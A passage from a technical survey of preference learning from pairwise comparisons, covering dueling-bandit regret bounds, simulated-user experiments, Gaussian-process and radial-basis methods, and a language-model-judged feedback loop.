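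Mistakes add a term to the bound that does not shrink. Under the logistic model, they cause a loss of at most 0.279 times the temperature per question, and the extra term is this maximum divided by α. With 20 randomly chosen challengers and a temperature of 0.1, the extra term is 0.56.

### Small steps in random directions

Yue and Joachims proved a bound for yes-or-no answers without assuming that challengers close part of the gap. Their search-engine algorithm, dueling bandit gradient descent, adjusts the settings w of a ranking function. In each round it does the following:

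1. Pick a random direction u of length 1.
2. Compare the results from w with those from an altered copy, w + δu.
3. If the copy wins, move to w + γu. Otherwise, keep w.

The algorithm is as likely to try a direction as its opposite, and the one that improves the results wins more often. On average, its moves therefore follow the slope of the win probability uphill, although it never measures that slope.

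The proof assumes that utility is a strictly concave function of the settings, so it has a single peak, and that the win probability is a smooth, symmetric S-shaped function of the margin. Regret is the probability, in excess of one half, that the best settings would beat each of the two versions shown. For large T, the total regret is at most about

2Rd√T/δ + 13δLT

where R is the radius of the region being searched and L limits how fast the win probability can change with the settings. A small δ makes the first term large, because two similar versions are hard to tell apart. A large δ makes the second term large, because the copy is a poor guide to the slope at w and may itself be a bad version to show. The best compromise makes δ proportional to T^(−1/4), and the bound becomes

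2T^(3/4) √(26RdL)

With ten settings and R = L = 1, this bound guarantees an average regret below 0.1 only after about 11 billion comparisons. The method may perform far better in practice, but a guarantee that requires so many comparisons is no use to one person choosing a text.

*Online Convex Optimization with Dueling Feedback* (Lu, Jadav and colleagues, 2026) studies a method that compares w + δu with w − δu and learns from either answer. The proof requires only that utility be concave, so it covers a weighted sum, and regret is measured in utility itself. The general bound still grows like T^(3/4), but it improves to roughly T^(2/3) for smooth utilities and √T for those that also curve downwards strongly enough. A weighted sum is smooth but has no curvature, so the T^(2/3) bound applies provided the system can produce an output for every point in a convex region of feature space, which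 a list of 20 texts does not allow.

### Stopping when no rival is plausible

UserAlign, the method of Pădurean and colleagues, works with a fixed list and decides for itself when to stop. Each round has four steps:

1. Find the weights of length at most S that best fit the answers so far, and take the candidate they rank highest. This is the model's favourite.
2. Collect all the weights of length at most S that fit the answers nearly as well. These are the plausible weights.
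3. Find the challenger that could beat the favourite by the largest margin under any plausible weights.
4. If that margin is at most ε, return the favourite and stop. Otherwise, ask the user to compare the two.

The misfit of a set of weights is the sum, over the answers, of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each answer. After t answers, weights count as plausible if their misfit exceeds the smallest possible misfit by no more than

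βₜ = 10d log(St/4d + e) + 2(e − 2 + S) log(1/q)

where q is the acceptable chance of failure. If the user's answers follow the logistic model, the true weights remain plausible throughout with probability at least 1 − q.

The first theorem is that, with probability at least 1 − q, the returned candidate is within ε of the best on the list. Step 3 searches every candidate and all plausible weights, which include the true ones, so the largest margin it finds is at least the true gap between the best candidate and the favourite. If the largest margin is at most ε, the true gap is too.

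The second theorem limits the number of questions. With the same probability, it is at most of the order of N log N, where

N = K²S²κ (d + log(1/q)) / max(ε, Δ)²

κ is large when some comparisons on the list are very one-sided, and Δ is the smallest difference in utility between two candidates. Δ can never exceed zero, because the definition covers each pair in both orders and so includes the negative of every positive difference. Including Δ should make the bound smaller when the candidates are well separated, but with this definition the bound depends on ε alone, and there is no bound when ε = 0.

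For 20 candidates, 64 features, S = 3, κ = 22, ε = 0.5 and a 5% chance of failure, the inequality in the proof gives an upper limit of about 1.5 billion questions. The limit is this high partly because of the factor K², which comes from limiting how often each pair can come up and summing over all pairs. This calculation doesn't use the information that an answer about one pair gives about others. *GL-LowPopArt* (2025) notes that other proofs have used the weighted sum to replace polynomial growth in K with growth in d or √(d log K). The K² is therefore probably due more to the proof than to the method.

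The set of plausible weights also shrinks very slowly. With S = 3, margins lie between −3 and 3, so one answer can change the difference in misfit between two sets of weights by at most 3. After 199 answers the difference is at most 597, but with 64 features βₜ is above 1,000, so the method cannot have ruled out any weights. In Pădurean and colleagues' simulations, the version covered by the proof was still asking questions at the limit of 199 whenever ε was 0.5 or less.

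The practical version therefore assumes every answer is correct and also rules out any weights that contradict one. The guarantee no longer holds for users who make mistakes, because a single wrong answer excludes the true weights. Under the logistic model with margins of at most 3, a user errs at least 4.7% of the time. The chance that the true weights have been excluded is at least 9% after two answers and 38% after ten, while the theorem's limit was 5% for the whole session. If contradictory answers leave no plausible weights, the system uses only the best-fitting weights. No challenger can then beat the favourite, so the session ends.

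If a user makes no mistakes, the reasoning behind the first theorem still holds in short sessions with many features, because the true weights always remain in the set. Pădurean and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that people usually have clear and stable preferences during a short session on one task.

### Why one-sided comparisons slow learning

Many of these bounds contain a factor κ, which is one divided by the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the possible margins. With temperature 1, the slope is 1/4 at a margin of zero and shrinks exponentially as the margin grows, so κ is about 22 for a largest margin of 3 and about 22,000 for a largest margin of 10. The slope matters because an answer gives little information where the curve is nearly flat. For example, if the true margin is 5 and the system's estimate is 8, the model predicts a win with probability 99.3% at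 the true margin and 99.97% at the estimate. The user's answer will almost certainly be the same either way, so it can hardly correct the estimate.

Ben Yahmed and colleagues report that several earlier methods for weighted sums have total regret of order κd√T. The proofs for these methods treat every comparison as no more informative than the most one-sided one. Two papers from September 2026 avoid this in the main term of their bounds.

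Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, choose pairs much as UserAlign does. The model's favourite meets the challenger with the highest value of

estimated utility + 2 × (most optimistic plausible margin − estimated margin)

Their proof first shows that if the system's estimates of a pair's margin are accurate, both candidates must be close to the best. The margin between them is then small, so the answer is informative. Rounds with inaccurate estimates can be uninformative, but their number grows only logarithmically with T. If all utilities lie between −B and B, total regret is at most of the order of

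d√(BT) + d²B²/s²

ignoring logarithmic factors, where s is the slope of the logistic curve at a margin of 2B. The growth of the first term with d and T matches a lower bound from 2024, so no method can improve on it in general. But the second term can dominate for a long time. With ten features and B = 1, it is about 9,000, and the first term does not overtake it until about 820,000 rounds.

Ben Yahmed and colleagues choose both candidates together, maximising the sum of their estimated utilities plus the uncertainty about the difference between those utilities. They conclude that learning from comparisons is statistically as efficient as observing utilities directly, up to a lower-order term that still contains κ.

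These rates depend heavily on the assumption that utility is a weighted sum. *Lipschitz Dueling Bandits over Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) assumes only that utility does not change abruptly. If the standard lower bound for numerical rewards holds, total regret with comparisons then grows at least as fast as T^((d+1)/(d+2)), where d is a measure of the problem's dimension. The table shows, for each rate, the factor by which the number of comparisons must grow to halve the average regret.

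| Setting | Total regret | Comparisons needed to halve average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, Zhang and colleagues, main term | √T | 4 times as many |
| Smooth concave utility, Lu and colleagues | T^(2/3) | 8 times as many |
| Strictly concave utility, Yue and Joachims | T^(3/4) | 16 times as many |
| No abrupt changes, dimension 10, lower bound | T^(11/12) | 4,096 times as many |

### What the proofs leave out

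**Missing features.** The bounds for weighted sums assume that some set of weights reproduces the user's utility exactly. The two September papers allow more flexible functions, but the true utility still has to be one of those functions. Research on numerical rewards suggests that average regret need not fall to zero when this assumption fails. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2022) describes a wrong model as corruption of the feedback, spread evenly over the rounds. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (2024) reports a proof that regret must grow in proportion to the total corruption in linear problems. With a constant error in every round, the total corruption grows like T, so regret can too.

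In a simulation by Shivaswamy and Joachims, users followed relevance ratings that no weighted sum could reproduce exactly, and average regret levelled off above zero. Existing guarantees can be too pessimistic because, as *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (2024) points out, they depend on the largest error in the model, even if large errors occur in only a few rounds.

**Changing preferences.** Lu and colleagues allow the user's ideal to move. Their bound on total regret becomes T^(3/4)√(1 + P/D), where P is the total distance the ideal moves and D is the width of the search region. Average regret still falls to zero if P grows more slowly than √T. If the ideal moves by the same amount every round, P grows in proportion to T and the bound no longer guarantees this.

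Dueling bandit gradient descent comes closest to always comparing new candidates with the current best, because it keeps its settings until an altered copy wins. In a long run, however, it then moves only part of the way towards that copy, so the new settings are not the ones that won. It also picks its challengers at random. The proof for coactive learning requires the system to show the model's favourite. If the system showed the current best instead, the middle term in the proof's first step could be positive, and the length of the weights might grow like T.

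In *Human-in-the-loop*, Wang, Xu and Jones (2025) compare each new state of a system, such as the temperature of a room, with the previous one, even if that one lost its own comparison. They prove that the settings approach the best ones to within an error that depends on the size of the random test steps and how slowly the system settles. Their proof requires strong curvature, which a weighted sum lacks.

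Zhang and colleagues' analysis suggests why convergence is hard to prove for this rule. An answer is informative only if the two candidates are close in utility, but early in a run the current best may be so poor that almost any sensible challenger beats it.

Later on, the user's mistakes can keep the current best from settling on the best candidate. Suppose only the two best candidates are still in contention, and the margin between them equals the temperature. The user then picks the worse one 27% of the time. If the system keeps comparing them, the worse candidate will be the current best after 27% of the rounds in the long run. A proof that the loop converges on the best candidate would therefore have to be about the candidate the model rates highest, or assume a rule that stops one mistake from replacing the current best.

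## Simulations in which the true utility is known

No proof covers the whole loop, so the evidence that it works comes from running it, mostly on simulated users. The experimenter fixes the true weights, or a goal such as keeping a pole upright, and a program answers each comparison accordingly, sometimes with errors added on purpose. The learning system receives only the answers. Because the experimenter knows the true utility, they can measure the regret exactly after every answer. They can also repeat the run a hundred times or try several rules on the same simulated user, whereas a real person could not answer afresh for each rule.

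Some simulated users have true weights on the same features that the system uses. Their preferences are fixed, the features capture them completely, and their mistakes follow a known formula. Experiments with these users can show whether the update and the choice of challenger work when every assumption holds, but not whether the assumptions hold for people. Other simulated users follow a simple rule, such as preferring the run in which a car reaches a hilltop sooner. This tests the model a little harder, because the rule need not be a weighted sum of the features. But these users still apply one clear criterion every time, whereas a person may get tired, forget the current best or change their aim.

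### Random challengers catch up as features are added

Akrour and colleagues first tested their 2012 system, APRIL, on an artificial problem. In each run, they drew the true weights at random from the unit sphere and generated 1,000 random candidates. APRIL compared candidates one at a time with the current best, and the score was the true utility of the current best. They averaged the results over 101 runs for each number of features (10, 20, 50 and 100).

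The simulations compared APRIL's approximation to expected utility of selection with an estimate of the same criterion from 10,000 sampled weight vectors. The two performed similarly. Random choice, the baseline, caught up as the number of features rose. A fourth rule picked the candidate with the most extreme value on any single feature, without using the user's answers. It did surprisingly well early on, especially with few features. Some of the early progress on this problem can therefore be made without learning, by showing extreme candidates and keeping whichever the user prefers.

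Both ways of calculating the criterion become less accurate as the number of features grows, but even an exact calculation would do worse relative to random choice. After 20 random challengers, the current best is the best of 21 random candidates, which ranks about 45th out of 1,000 on average, whether there are 10 features or 100. A system that learns weights needs more answers when there are more features, because each answer gives information along only one direction. With 100 features and true weights drawn evenly from the sphere, 20 answers cover on average a fifth of the squared length of the true weight vector. The cosine of the angle between the estimated and true weights can therefore average no more than about 0.45, where 1 is a perfect match. With 10 features, 10 answers can cover every direction.

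This means that, without a good prior, systems that describe outputs by an embedding with dozens or hundreds of numbers and ask only a few questions may do little better than showing random candidates and letting the user keep the best.

### Control tasks

Akrour and colleagues also tested APRIL on two tasks in which each candidate was the behaviour produced by a small neural network. In the mountain car task, an underpowered car has to build up enough speed to climb out of a valley. The program chose the run that reached the top sooner or, if neither did, the one that came closer. In the cancer task, the network sets a simulated patient's drug dose each month for a year. High doses shrink the tumour but raise toxicity, and the program chose the run that ended with the lower sum of tumour size and toxicity.

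The benchmark was inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what an expert values from a demonstration of good behaviour. It found the best policy in the second round of the cancer task and after an average of 7 rounds with the mountain car. APRIL matched its performance after about 15 comparisons on both tasks, without a demonstration. CMA-ES, a general-purpose optimiser, did not match it on either task in the rounds tested.

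The mountain car result is evidence that the method can tolerate an imperfect model. Each run stopped when the car reached the top, so no feature recorded its arrival, and the program's rule was not a weighted sum of the features. But neither task included random challengers as a baseline, so although the results show that 15 comparisons were enough, they don't show how much the choice of challenger contributed.

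The 2014 system replaced APRIL's approximations with a sampled posterior. Akrour and colleagues report these results, with figures for an earlier method by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli:

| Task | True utility | Comparisons needed | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world with 25 squares | Fixed weights on the time spent in each square | 30 | not tested |
| Cart-pole | Share of the run with the pole balanced | 2 | about 15 |
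| Bicycle | Higher when the bicycle leans less | 15 | about 20 |

The features explain much of the difference between tasks. For the cart-pole, each of nine features measured how much time the pole spent near one combination of angle and speed. The feature closest to upright balance received the highest weight, so the system mainly had to learn which feature matched the goal. In the grid world, the features recorded the time spent in each square but not which squares were next to each other. Learning that one square was good therefore revealed nothing about its neighbours, and Akrour and colleagues attribute the slow progress to this.

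Such low numbers depend on a short list of suitable features. *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback*, a later set of slides on the same line of research, states that methods based on deep neural networks need 500 or more answers, which it calls unrealistic. It also acknowledges that most of the research has used simulated users.

The comparison with the earlier method is only rough, because the two systems gave the user different kinds of comparisons. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli showed pairs of short runs from the same starting point. A cart-pole run lasted 10 or 20 steps, compared with 3,000 in the 2014 study, so each comparison required much less of the user. Their cart also had to stay near the middle of its track, but their bicycle task was simpler in one respect, because the rider had only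 five possible actions while the 2014 system chose from a continuous range. Akrour and colleagues attribute their advantage on the bicycle task to learning weights on behaviour, which required a fifth as many parameters as learning the policy directly.

Wilson and colleagues made the missing comparison with random questions, but their system chose both runs in each pair. Their program answered the questions using a hand-designed target policy, usually preferring the run closer to what that policy would have done. On the mountain car, it took more than 500 random questions to match 50 chosen ones. Random policies often behaved almost identically, so comparing them revealed little.

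Among the other tasks, choosing questions carefully helped considerably with the cart-pole, but only slightly with the bicycle and the acrobot, a two-link robot that has to swing up into a handstand. For the acrobot, 25 random questions were enough. The bicycle runs started close to balance, where good policies were fairly common and easy to tell from bad ones. Careful selection therefore helps most when random candidates are hard to tell apart.

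### Tests on physical robots

The 2014 study also included Nao, a humanoid robot 58 cm tall, which had to reach a target posture such as raising a hand. This took 10 comparisons when the robot had 13 possible states and 24 when it had 20, averaged over five runs. In the 20-state version, the robot had ten actions to reach the target and the shortest route took all ten, so a single wrong action meant failure. The shortest route in the 13-state version took five.

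Akrour and colleagues do not state who or what answered the questions in the Nao test. The test shows that the procedure can run on a physical robot, but it isn't evidence that the procedure works with human users.

In an earlier robot test, the researchers gave the answers themselves rather than simulating them. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2013), in *Interactive Robot Education*, trained a small wheeled robot to drive up to another robot that stood still with its lights on. After each attempt, the experimenter triggered the robot's front sensors if it had done better than the current best, or its back sensors if it had done worse. The robot learned to reach the target within five answers in all five training runs.

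In one session, the experimenter's third answer mistakenly favored a run that had spent much less time at the target. The system then gave its highest weight to having nothing in sight, but it recovered one round later. This is a small example of recovery from a real human error. But the experimenters knew the exact goal and how the system worked, so they resembled a simulated user more than someone whose taste is hard to describe.

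### When the system trusts the user too little

In the grid world, the simulated user made mistakes according to the ridge model, in which the user never errs beyond a margin M. The experimenters varied the user's true M and the system's assumed M independently, using values of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. A system that assumes too high an M underestimates the user's competence.

Progress depended mainly on the user's true competence. In the 2013 report of the same experiment, Akrour and colleagues note that a user with a true M of 0.25 and a system that assumed 1 still learned faster together than a user with a true M of 0.5 and a system that assumed the correct value. But users unexpectedly made more mistakes when the system underestimated them, even though the formula for their errors had not changed.

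The reason is that a system that expects more errors from the user learns less from each answer. If one set of weights predicts that the challenger will win by 0.15 and another predicts that it will lose by 0.15, a win multiplies the odds of the first set over the second by about 20 when the assumed M is 0.25, but by only about 2.5 when it is 1. The system therefore takes longer to find good challengers and keeps showing poor candidates that are hard to rank. A user with a true M of 0.25 errs about 24% of the time at a margin of 0.05, but only 5% of the time at a margin of 0.15. These mistakes slow the system further. Expecting few errors from a competent user has the opposite effect, because better candidates lead to clearer answers.

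This is an argument against setting M very high just to be safe. However, the experiment never tested an assumed M lower than the true one. Setting M too low may be worse under this model, since one mistake at a margin above the assumed M permanently rules out the true weights. The feedback effect also depends on poor candidates being close in utility, but a real user might easily rank two drafts that are bad in different ways.

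### Choosing from a list of products

Viappiani and Boutilier tested their rules on fixed lists of 81 artificial products, 187 student rentals and 506 Boston homes, where the best option is known exactly. They drew random weights for 20 to 50 simulated users per test, and used the distribution they drew from as the system's prior. This is a generous assumption, because the designers of a real system have to guess how tastes vary.

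Their greedy rule builds each question around the option the model rates highest. With pairs, it therefore resembles the loop, except that this option takes the place of the current best. Query iteration can replace every option in the set. In the tests below, it started from the options that were best under randomly drawn weights.

| List | Options per question | Temperature of logistic errors | Rounds to find the best, greedy | Rounds to find the best, query iteration |
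|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rentals | 2 | no errors | 10 to 15 | somewhat more |
| Rentals | 3 | 0.05 | 5 | 8 |
| Rentals | 3 | 0.2 | about 12 | 10 |
| Boston homes | 2 | 0.05 | about 10 | about 10 |
| Boston homes | 2 | 0.2 | failed in a few runs | performed well |

With pairs and error-free answers, the greedy rule did almost as well as an exact search for the best pair. This supports fixing one side of the comparison at the model's favourite, at least for the rentals. In the last row, however, where answers about Boston homes were noisy, the greedy rule usually found the best home but sometimes got stuck on a worse one. Viappiani and Boutilier conclude that the rule's theoretical guarantee may not be enough in practice. Query iteration did not have this problem, but the test does not show whether that was because it can replace both options.

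Showing the options with the highest expected utility worked poorly in early rounds. With three rentals per question and no errors, this strategy only gradually caught up with query iteration. The top three options are often similar, so the user's choice among them reveals little.

The simulations also support choosing each question as if the user will answer it without error. At a temperature of 0.1, the theoretical limit on the expected loss from a mistake is 0.028. Across all pairs, the average loss was 0.009 for rentals and 0.003 for Boston homes. Viappiani and Boutilier mention other experiments in which allowing for errors when choosing the options brought no advantage.

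In tests of minimax regret, which needs no prior, the system kept asking questions after it had found the best option. With three rentals per question and error-free answers, it was recommending the best rental after about 25 rounds, but took about 35 to prove that it was the best. A user who could recognise a good result might have stopped about ten questions earlier.

### Current best or free choice of pair?

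None of these experiments compares the loop with an otherwise identical system that chooses both candidates freely. In 2014, Akrour and colleagues left that comparison to future work. The closest test with a weighted sum is in *Real-time Multiattribute Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Guo and Sanner, 2010), which gave each possible value of a product's attributes its own weight. One version of the system searched all pairs, and another searched only pairs that included the item the model ranked highest.

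On a list of 20 products, the restriction made almost no difference. From the third question onwards, every pair chosen by the full search included the favourite. Choosing a question took about 10 seconds with the full search and 1 second with the restricted one. The full search was too slow for lists of 120 computers and 506 Boston homes, so Guo and Sanner tested only the restricted version there. It was among the best of the rules they tried, but without the full search for comparison, the tests on the larger lists don't show whether the restriction made the results worse.

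Their criterion may partly explain the result. It estimates how much an answer would reduce the largest expected loss from recommending the favourite instead of another product. A question about the favourite bears directly on that loss, so the criterion steered the full search towards pairs that include it. Another criterion might choose different pairs. In the laptop example, the best pair under expected utility of selection leaves out both favourites.

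Guo and Sanner deliberately gave the simulated user a different response model from the one their system assumed. This is a fairer test than using the same model for both, but the user still made very few mistakes. The attribute weights ranged from 1 to 100, and two weights drawn uniformly from that range differ by about 33 on average. At a margin of only 5, the user's chance of preferring the wrong product was below 1%. The test therefore could not show much about fixing one side of the comparison when answers are unreliable.

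The simulation also compared new candidates with the one that had the highest predicted utility, not with the last winner, which may not reflect everything the system has learned. The result is therefore encouraging for a system that always uses the candidate with the highest predicted utility, but weaker evidence for one that always uses the last winner.

### Is the posterior worth the trouble?

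In the later *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann (2016) still compared new runs with the best runs so far but simplified the rest of the method. Each round, they generated ten new runs by randomly varying the robot's actions, and the system chose the one with the highest estimated utility as the challenger. One version estimated the weights by sampling from a posterior, while another used linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find a single set.

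On the 2014 grid world, the version with a single set of weights did better than the sampled versions and the 2014 system. On a bicycle task, it did about as well as the posterior average. On a pendulum swing-up task, it improved fastest at first, but the most probable sampled weights did better in the end. Linear programming took less than 0.1 seconds, while sampling took 80 to 150 seconds. Wirth and colleagues conclude that random variation may be enough if the system controls how quickly that variation decreases, so a more elaborate search for informative candidates might be unnecessary.

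Wirth and colleagues also changed how the robot learned from the estimated utility, so the comparison with the 2014 system does not isolate the value of a posterior. Their own versions are easier to compare because they differed only in how they estimated the weights. But the simulated user always answered correctly, and no version used the spread of the posterior to choose the challenger. The tests therefore did not examine the two main reasons for keeping a posterior, which are to limit the damage from wrong answers and to find informative questions.

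## Methods that keep the comparison but drop the linear weights

With a weighted sum, a single answer affects the estimated utility of every candidate, including candidates unlike any the user has seen. This reduces the number of questions needed if the features are right, but makes the estimates misleading if they are wrong. Some methods still learn from comparisons but use a more flexible model of utility, or no model. Their results help show what the linear weights contribute.

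### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process assumes only that similar candidates have similar utilities. Take a photo editor with one brightness slider, which runs from 0 to 100. Before the first answer, the model treats the utility at each slider position as an unknown number with a bell-shaped distribution around zero. A formula called the *kernel* sets the correlation between the utilities at any two positions x and x′. A common choice is

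k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/2ℓ²)

The *length scale* ℓ is the distance over which the user's taste changes noticeably. Utilities at positions ℓ apart have a correlation of 0.61, which falls to 0.01 at 3ℓ.

Because of these correlations, an answer about two photos also changes the estimates for similar photos. Wu and Gardner give the exact change in the average utility of any candidate x after a win:

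Cov(U(x), margin)/√(v + s²) × λ

Here v is the variance of the margin before the answer, and s is the standard deviation of the noise in the user's answers. When s is zero, this is the moment-matching formula for error-free answers, and λ is again larger when the win was a surprise.

Suppose ℓ is 10, s is 1 and the user prefers a photo with a brightness of 40 to one with a brightness of 60. The table compares the resulting estimates with those from a weighted sum whose only feature is brightness. Both rows show utility relative to a brightness of 50. The weighted sum's prior makes the two models give the same estimates for the photos the user compared.

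| Brightness | 0 | 30 | 40 | 45 | 50 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.00 | −0.42 | −0.01 |
| Weighted sum | 2.09 | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.00 | −0.42 | −1.67 |

Under the weighted sum, darker is always better, so a completely black photo gets the highest estimate. The answer has almost no effect on the Gaussian process's estimate for a black photo, because that photo is too different from the two the user saw. The Gaussian process can therefore represent an ideal brightness in the middle of the range without a squared feature. However, each answer affects fewer candidates. With ten sliders, an answer has much effect only on candidates that are close to one of the compared photos on every slider that matters.

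If the kernel is the inner product of two candidates' features, the Gaussian process is a weighted sum of those features with a Gaussian prior on the weights. Using linear weights therefore means making a strong assumption about which candidates resemble each other.

The formula is exact for one answer, but combining several answers requires an approximation. *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Menn, Kober and colleagues, 2026) uses the Laplace approximation, this time to find the most probable utilities of the candidates shown so far. The model then interpolates between these utilities to estimate those of unseen candidates.

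The system also needs values for the length scales, usually one for each slider, and a few answers reveal little about them. The first answer reveals nothing, because the two candidates are equally likely to win whatever the length scale. Later answers help, but the system must also learn the utilities from them. In simulations, Menn and colleagues found that some methods, including one that chooses pairs by expected utility of selection, were sensitive to whether the length scales were given in advance or had to be learned. The algorithm POP-BO sets such values from direct measurements of utility, which a real user cannot provide.

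### GLISp: a smooth surface without probabilities

GLISp, a method from Bemporad and Piga (2019), in *Active preference learning based on radial basis functions*, follows the loop exactly, comparing each new candidate with the current best. It places a smooth bump at every candidate tried so far and estimates utility as

β₁b(x, x₁) + β₂b(x, x₂) + … + β_N b(x, x_N)

where b(x, xᵢ) is the height at x of the bump centred on candidate xᵢ. A typical bump is 1/(1 + (εd)²), where d measures the distance between x and xᵢ, and ε sets the width. The estimate is still a weighted sum, but its features are similarities to earlier candidates, so nobody has to choose them in advance.

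GLISp finds the weights β by solving nearly the same optimisation problem as the support vector machine in APRIL. The user may also answer that two candidates are equally good, in which case their scores have to be close.

GLISp adds a bonus to each challenger's estimated utility that grows with distance from the candidates already tried, because the challenger with the highest estimate might be only a local peak. The bonus doesn't depend on the fitted surface, so the search keeps exploring even when the surface is wrong. A second version picks the candidate with the highest estimated probability of beating the current best. The two versions performed about equally well.

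To choose the width of the bumps, GLISp leaves out one answer at a time, fits the surface to the others and checks whether it predicts the missing one. Bemporad and Piga leave out single answers rather than larger groups because there are so few answers. They never leave out answers that involve the current best, since predictions about that candidate matter most.

On ten standard optimisation problems with two to eight settings, GLISp generally came closer to the optimum than the Gaussian process method of Brochu and colleagues after the same number of comparisons. It was also faster on nearly every problem, taking between 1 and 70 seconds per run, compared with 13 to 306 seconds for the Gaussian process method. In all 20 runs of each problem, a program answered every comparison correctly, so these tests don't show how well GLISp works when some answers are wrong.

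On another problem with two settings, the surface led the search to the right values even though its shape was quite different from the true utility's. Bemporad and Piga note that such a surface may not predict comparisons far from the candidates already tried. This matters little if the user needs one good output, but it makes the surface a poor record of the user's tastes for later requests.

### Looking one answer ahead

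The knowledge gradient maximises expected posterior utility. It usually requires approximating the posterior for each possible answer, but the formula above gives the new average utilities directly. Wu and Gardner tested this rule on six functions with two to seven settings. Each run began with four random comparisons per setting, followed by 100 chosen ones, and they averaged the results over 20 runs. The simulated user wrongly answered 10% of comparisons between candidates in the top 1% in one version of the test, and 30% in the other. The knowledge gradient beat the other rules on all but one function at the lower error rate, and still did better than most of the other rules at the higher one.

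The tests compared the knowledge gradient with other methods, including expected utility of selection, a simpler rule that chooses the pair as if the next answer will be correct. The simpler rule did better in a separate test with error-free answers, where its final recommendation fell short of the optimum by 0.0182, compared with 0.0191 for the knowledge gradient. The knowledge gradient assumed noisy answers, so it avoided comparing similar candidates even though the answers would have been reliable. Its more exact calculation therefore helps only if the assumption about noise is roughly right.

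An ordinary expected improvement rule, designed for numerical measurements, was also competitive. With more than 100 answers, the choice among sensible rules made only a modest difference. The tests are less informative about a user who will answer ten questions, because the first eight comparisons were random even on the smallest problems.

### When there are many settings

A Gaussian process has difficulty with dozens of settings because most candidates are far from anything the user has judged. Earlier methods addressed this by assuming that preferences depend on only a few directions in the space of settings. Menn and colleagues drop this assumption and instead search near a promising candidate.

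The simplest of their methods, TuRPBO, keeps a box around the current best and picks challengers from inside it. The box grows after several wins in a row and shrinks after several losses. Another method, PrefSQP, compares the current point with as many random nearby points as there are settings. It uses the answers to estimate the slope and curvature of the utility, then searches in the direction in which utility should rise.

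Menn and colleagues first tested these methods on random functions with 8 to 96 settings. They used ten comparisons per setting and added noise to the utilities that determined each answer. Local search did best when there were many settings and utility changed quickly from place to place. On smoother functions, searching the whole space often did better, because some local searches got stuck near a poor starting point.

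They also tuned controllers for two simulated walking robots with 33 and 102 settings. Each run started with five random trials per setting, and the best of these became the starting point. TuRPBO found the best final controllers on both tasks. GLISp came close in final performance, but the challengers it proposed during the search were much worse on average, which would matter to a person who had to evaluate them. Without the initial trials, the purely local methods were less reliable.

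For the larger robot, this meant 510 random trials followed by 1,020 rounds of search. Local search makes such problems manageable when a program can answer a thousand questions, but one person could hardly answer that many. A weighted sum of a few good features would need far fewer answers, if someone could find those features.

### When candidates are expensive to produce

Comparing two new candidates means producing both of them. Erarslan, Sevilla Salcedo and colleagues (2025), in *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, count this cost separately from the cost of the user's judgement. If p is the cost of producing a candidate and e the cost of a judgement, a round costs:

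| Comparison | Cost per round |
|---|---|
| Two new candidates | 2p + e |
| One new candidate with the previous one | p + e |
| One new candidate with each of five earlier ones | p + 5e |

They used the same selection rule, expected utility of selection, in all three ways. When judgements used most of the resources, comparing two new candidates worked best, but keeping one side of the comparison fixed was only slightly worse. When judging and producing candidates used similar resources, comparing each new candidate with the previous one was consistently best. When production used most of the resources, it helped to compare each new candidate with several earlier ones.

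This experiment comes close to the missing test, which would compare the loop with choosing both candidates freely. The result is encouraging, but each new pair included the previous candidate, even if it had just lost. Keeping the current best instead might work better, since the previous candidate may be poor, though the experiment did not test this.

Erarslan and colleagues also let the user answer "can't tell". In their model, the user gives this answer when the perceived margin is smaller than a threshold γ, which the system learns. If z is the true margin and s is the standard deviation of the noise in the perceived margin, the challenger wins with probability Φ((z − γ)/s), loses with probability Φ((−z − γ)/s), and the user answers "can't tell" with the remaining probability. This third answer shows that the two candidates are close in utility, which a forced choice would not show.

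Their full method chooses the challenger whose comparison with the previous candidate should reveal most about the highest achievable utility. They tested it on seven functions, with 30 runs per function and 30 rounds per run. Between 10% and 34% of random pairs were too close for the simulated user to tell apart. The method had the lowest average regret on all seven functions. On one typical function, regret was 0.020, compared with 0.031 for a version without the threshold and 0.034 for expected utility of selection. The simulated user followed the response model that the method assumes, which favours the method. When the user could always tell candidates apart, expected utility of selection did better.

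The study also included a trial in which three operators with different amounts of experience used the method to adjust a machine that turns powdered ingredients into a plant-based meat substitute. They could change the temperature, the water feed rate and the screw speed. Each new sample took 5 to 10 minutes to produce, and the operators had to judge it warm, so they could compare it reliably only with the previous one.

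Each operator completed 30 rounds, the first 15 with settings fixed in advance, and then tried the settings the model rated highest. All three were satisfied with the result. Each then tried one to four times to improve on it by hand, but none preferred their own version. The trial shows that the method is practical with three settings. It did not compare the method with any other, and Erarslan and colleagues do not treat it as evidence that the operators found the best possible settings.

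### No utility model at all

Lee, Boen and Finn (2025), in *Feedback Descent*, keep the current best but do not estimate utility. A language model writes each challenger, and a judge explains every choice:

1. The language model writes a first version from a description of the task.
2. Given the current best and all the feedback so far, it writes a challenger.
3. The judge picks the better version and explains why it is better and what to improve.
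4. The system saves the explanation, whichever version won. If the challenger won, it becomes the current best.

For a drawing of a unicorn, the feedback might be "add a shadow to the unicorn's mane". The system can apply this advice directly in the next version, whereas with only a yes or no it would have to find out by trial and error that a shadow was needed. Lee and colleagues tested the method on drawings, prompts and molecules, using only non-human judges.

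**Drawings.** The system wrote code for pictures of a skyline, a mushroom, a robot and a unicorn, each in five styles. The language model GPT-5-mini judged each pair in both orders, and a win counted only if the two verdicts agreed. After five rounds, the results beat ordinary direct prompting every time in 19 of the 20 combinations and 83% of the time in the other. They beat direct prompting that included the judge's criteria every time in 13 combinations and between 50% and 94% of the time in the rest.

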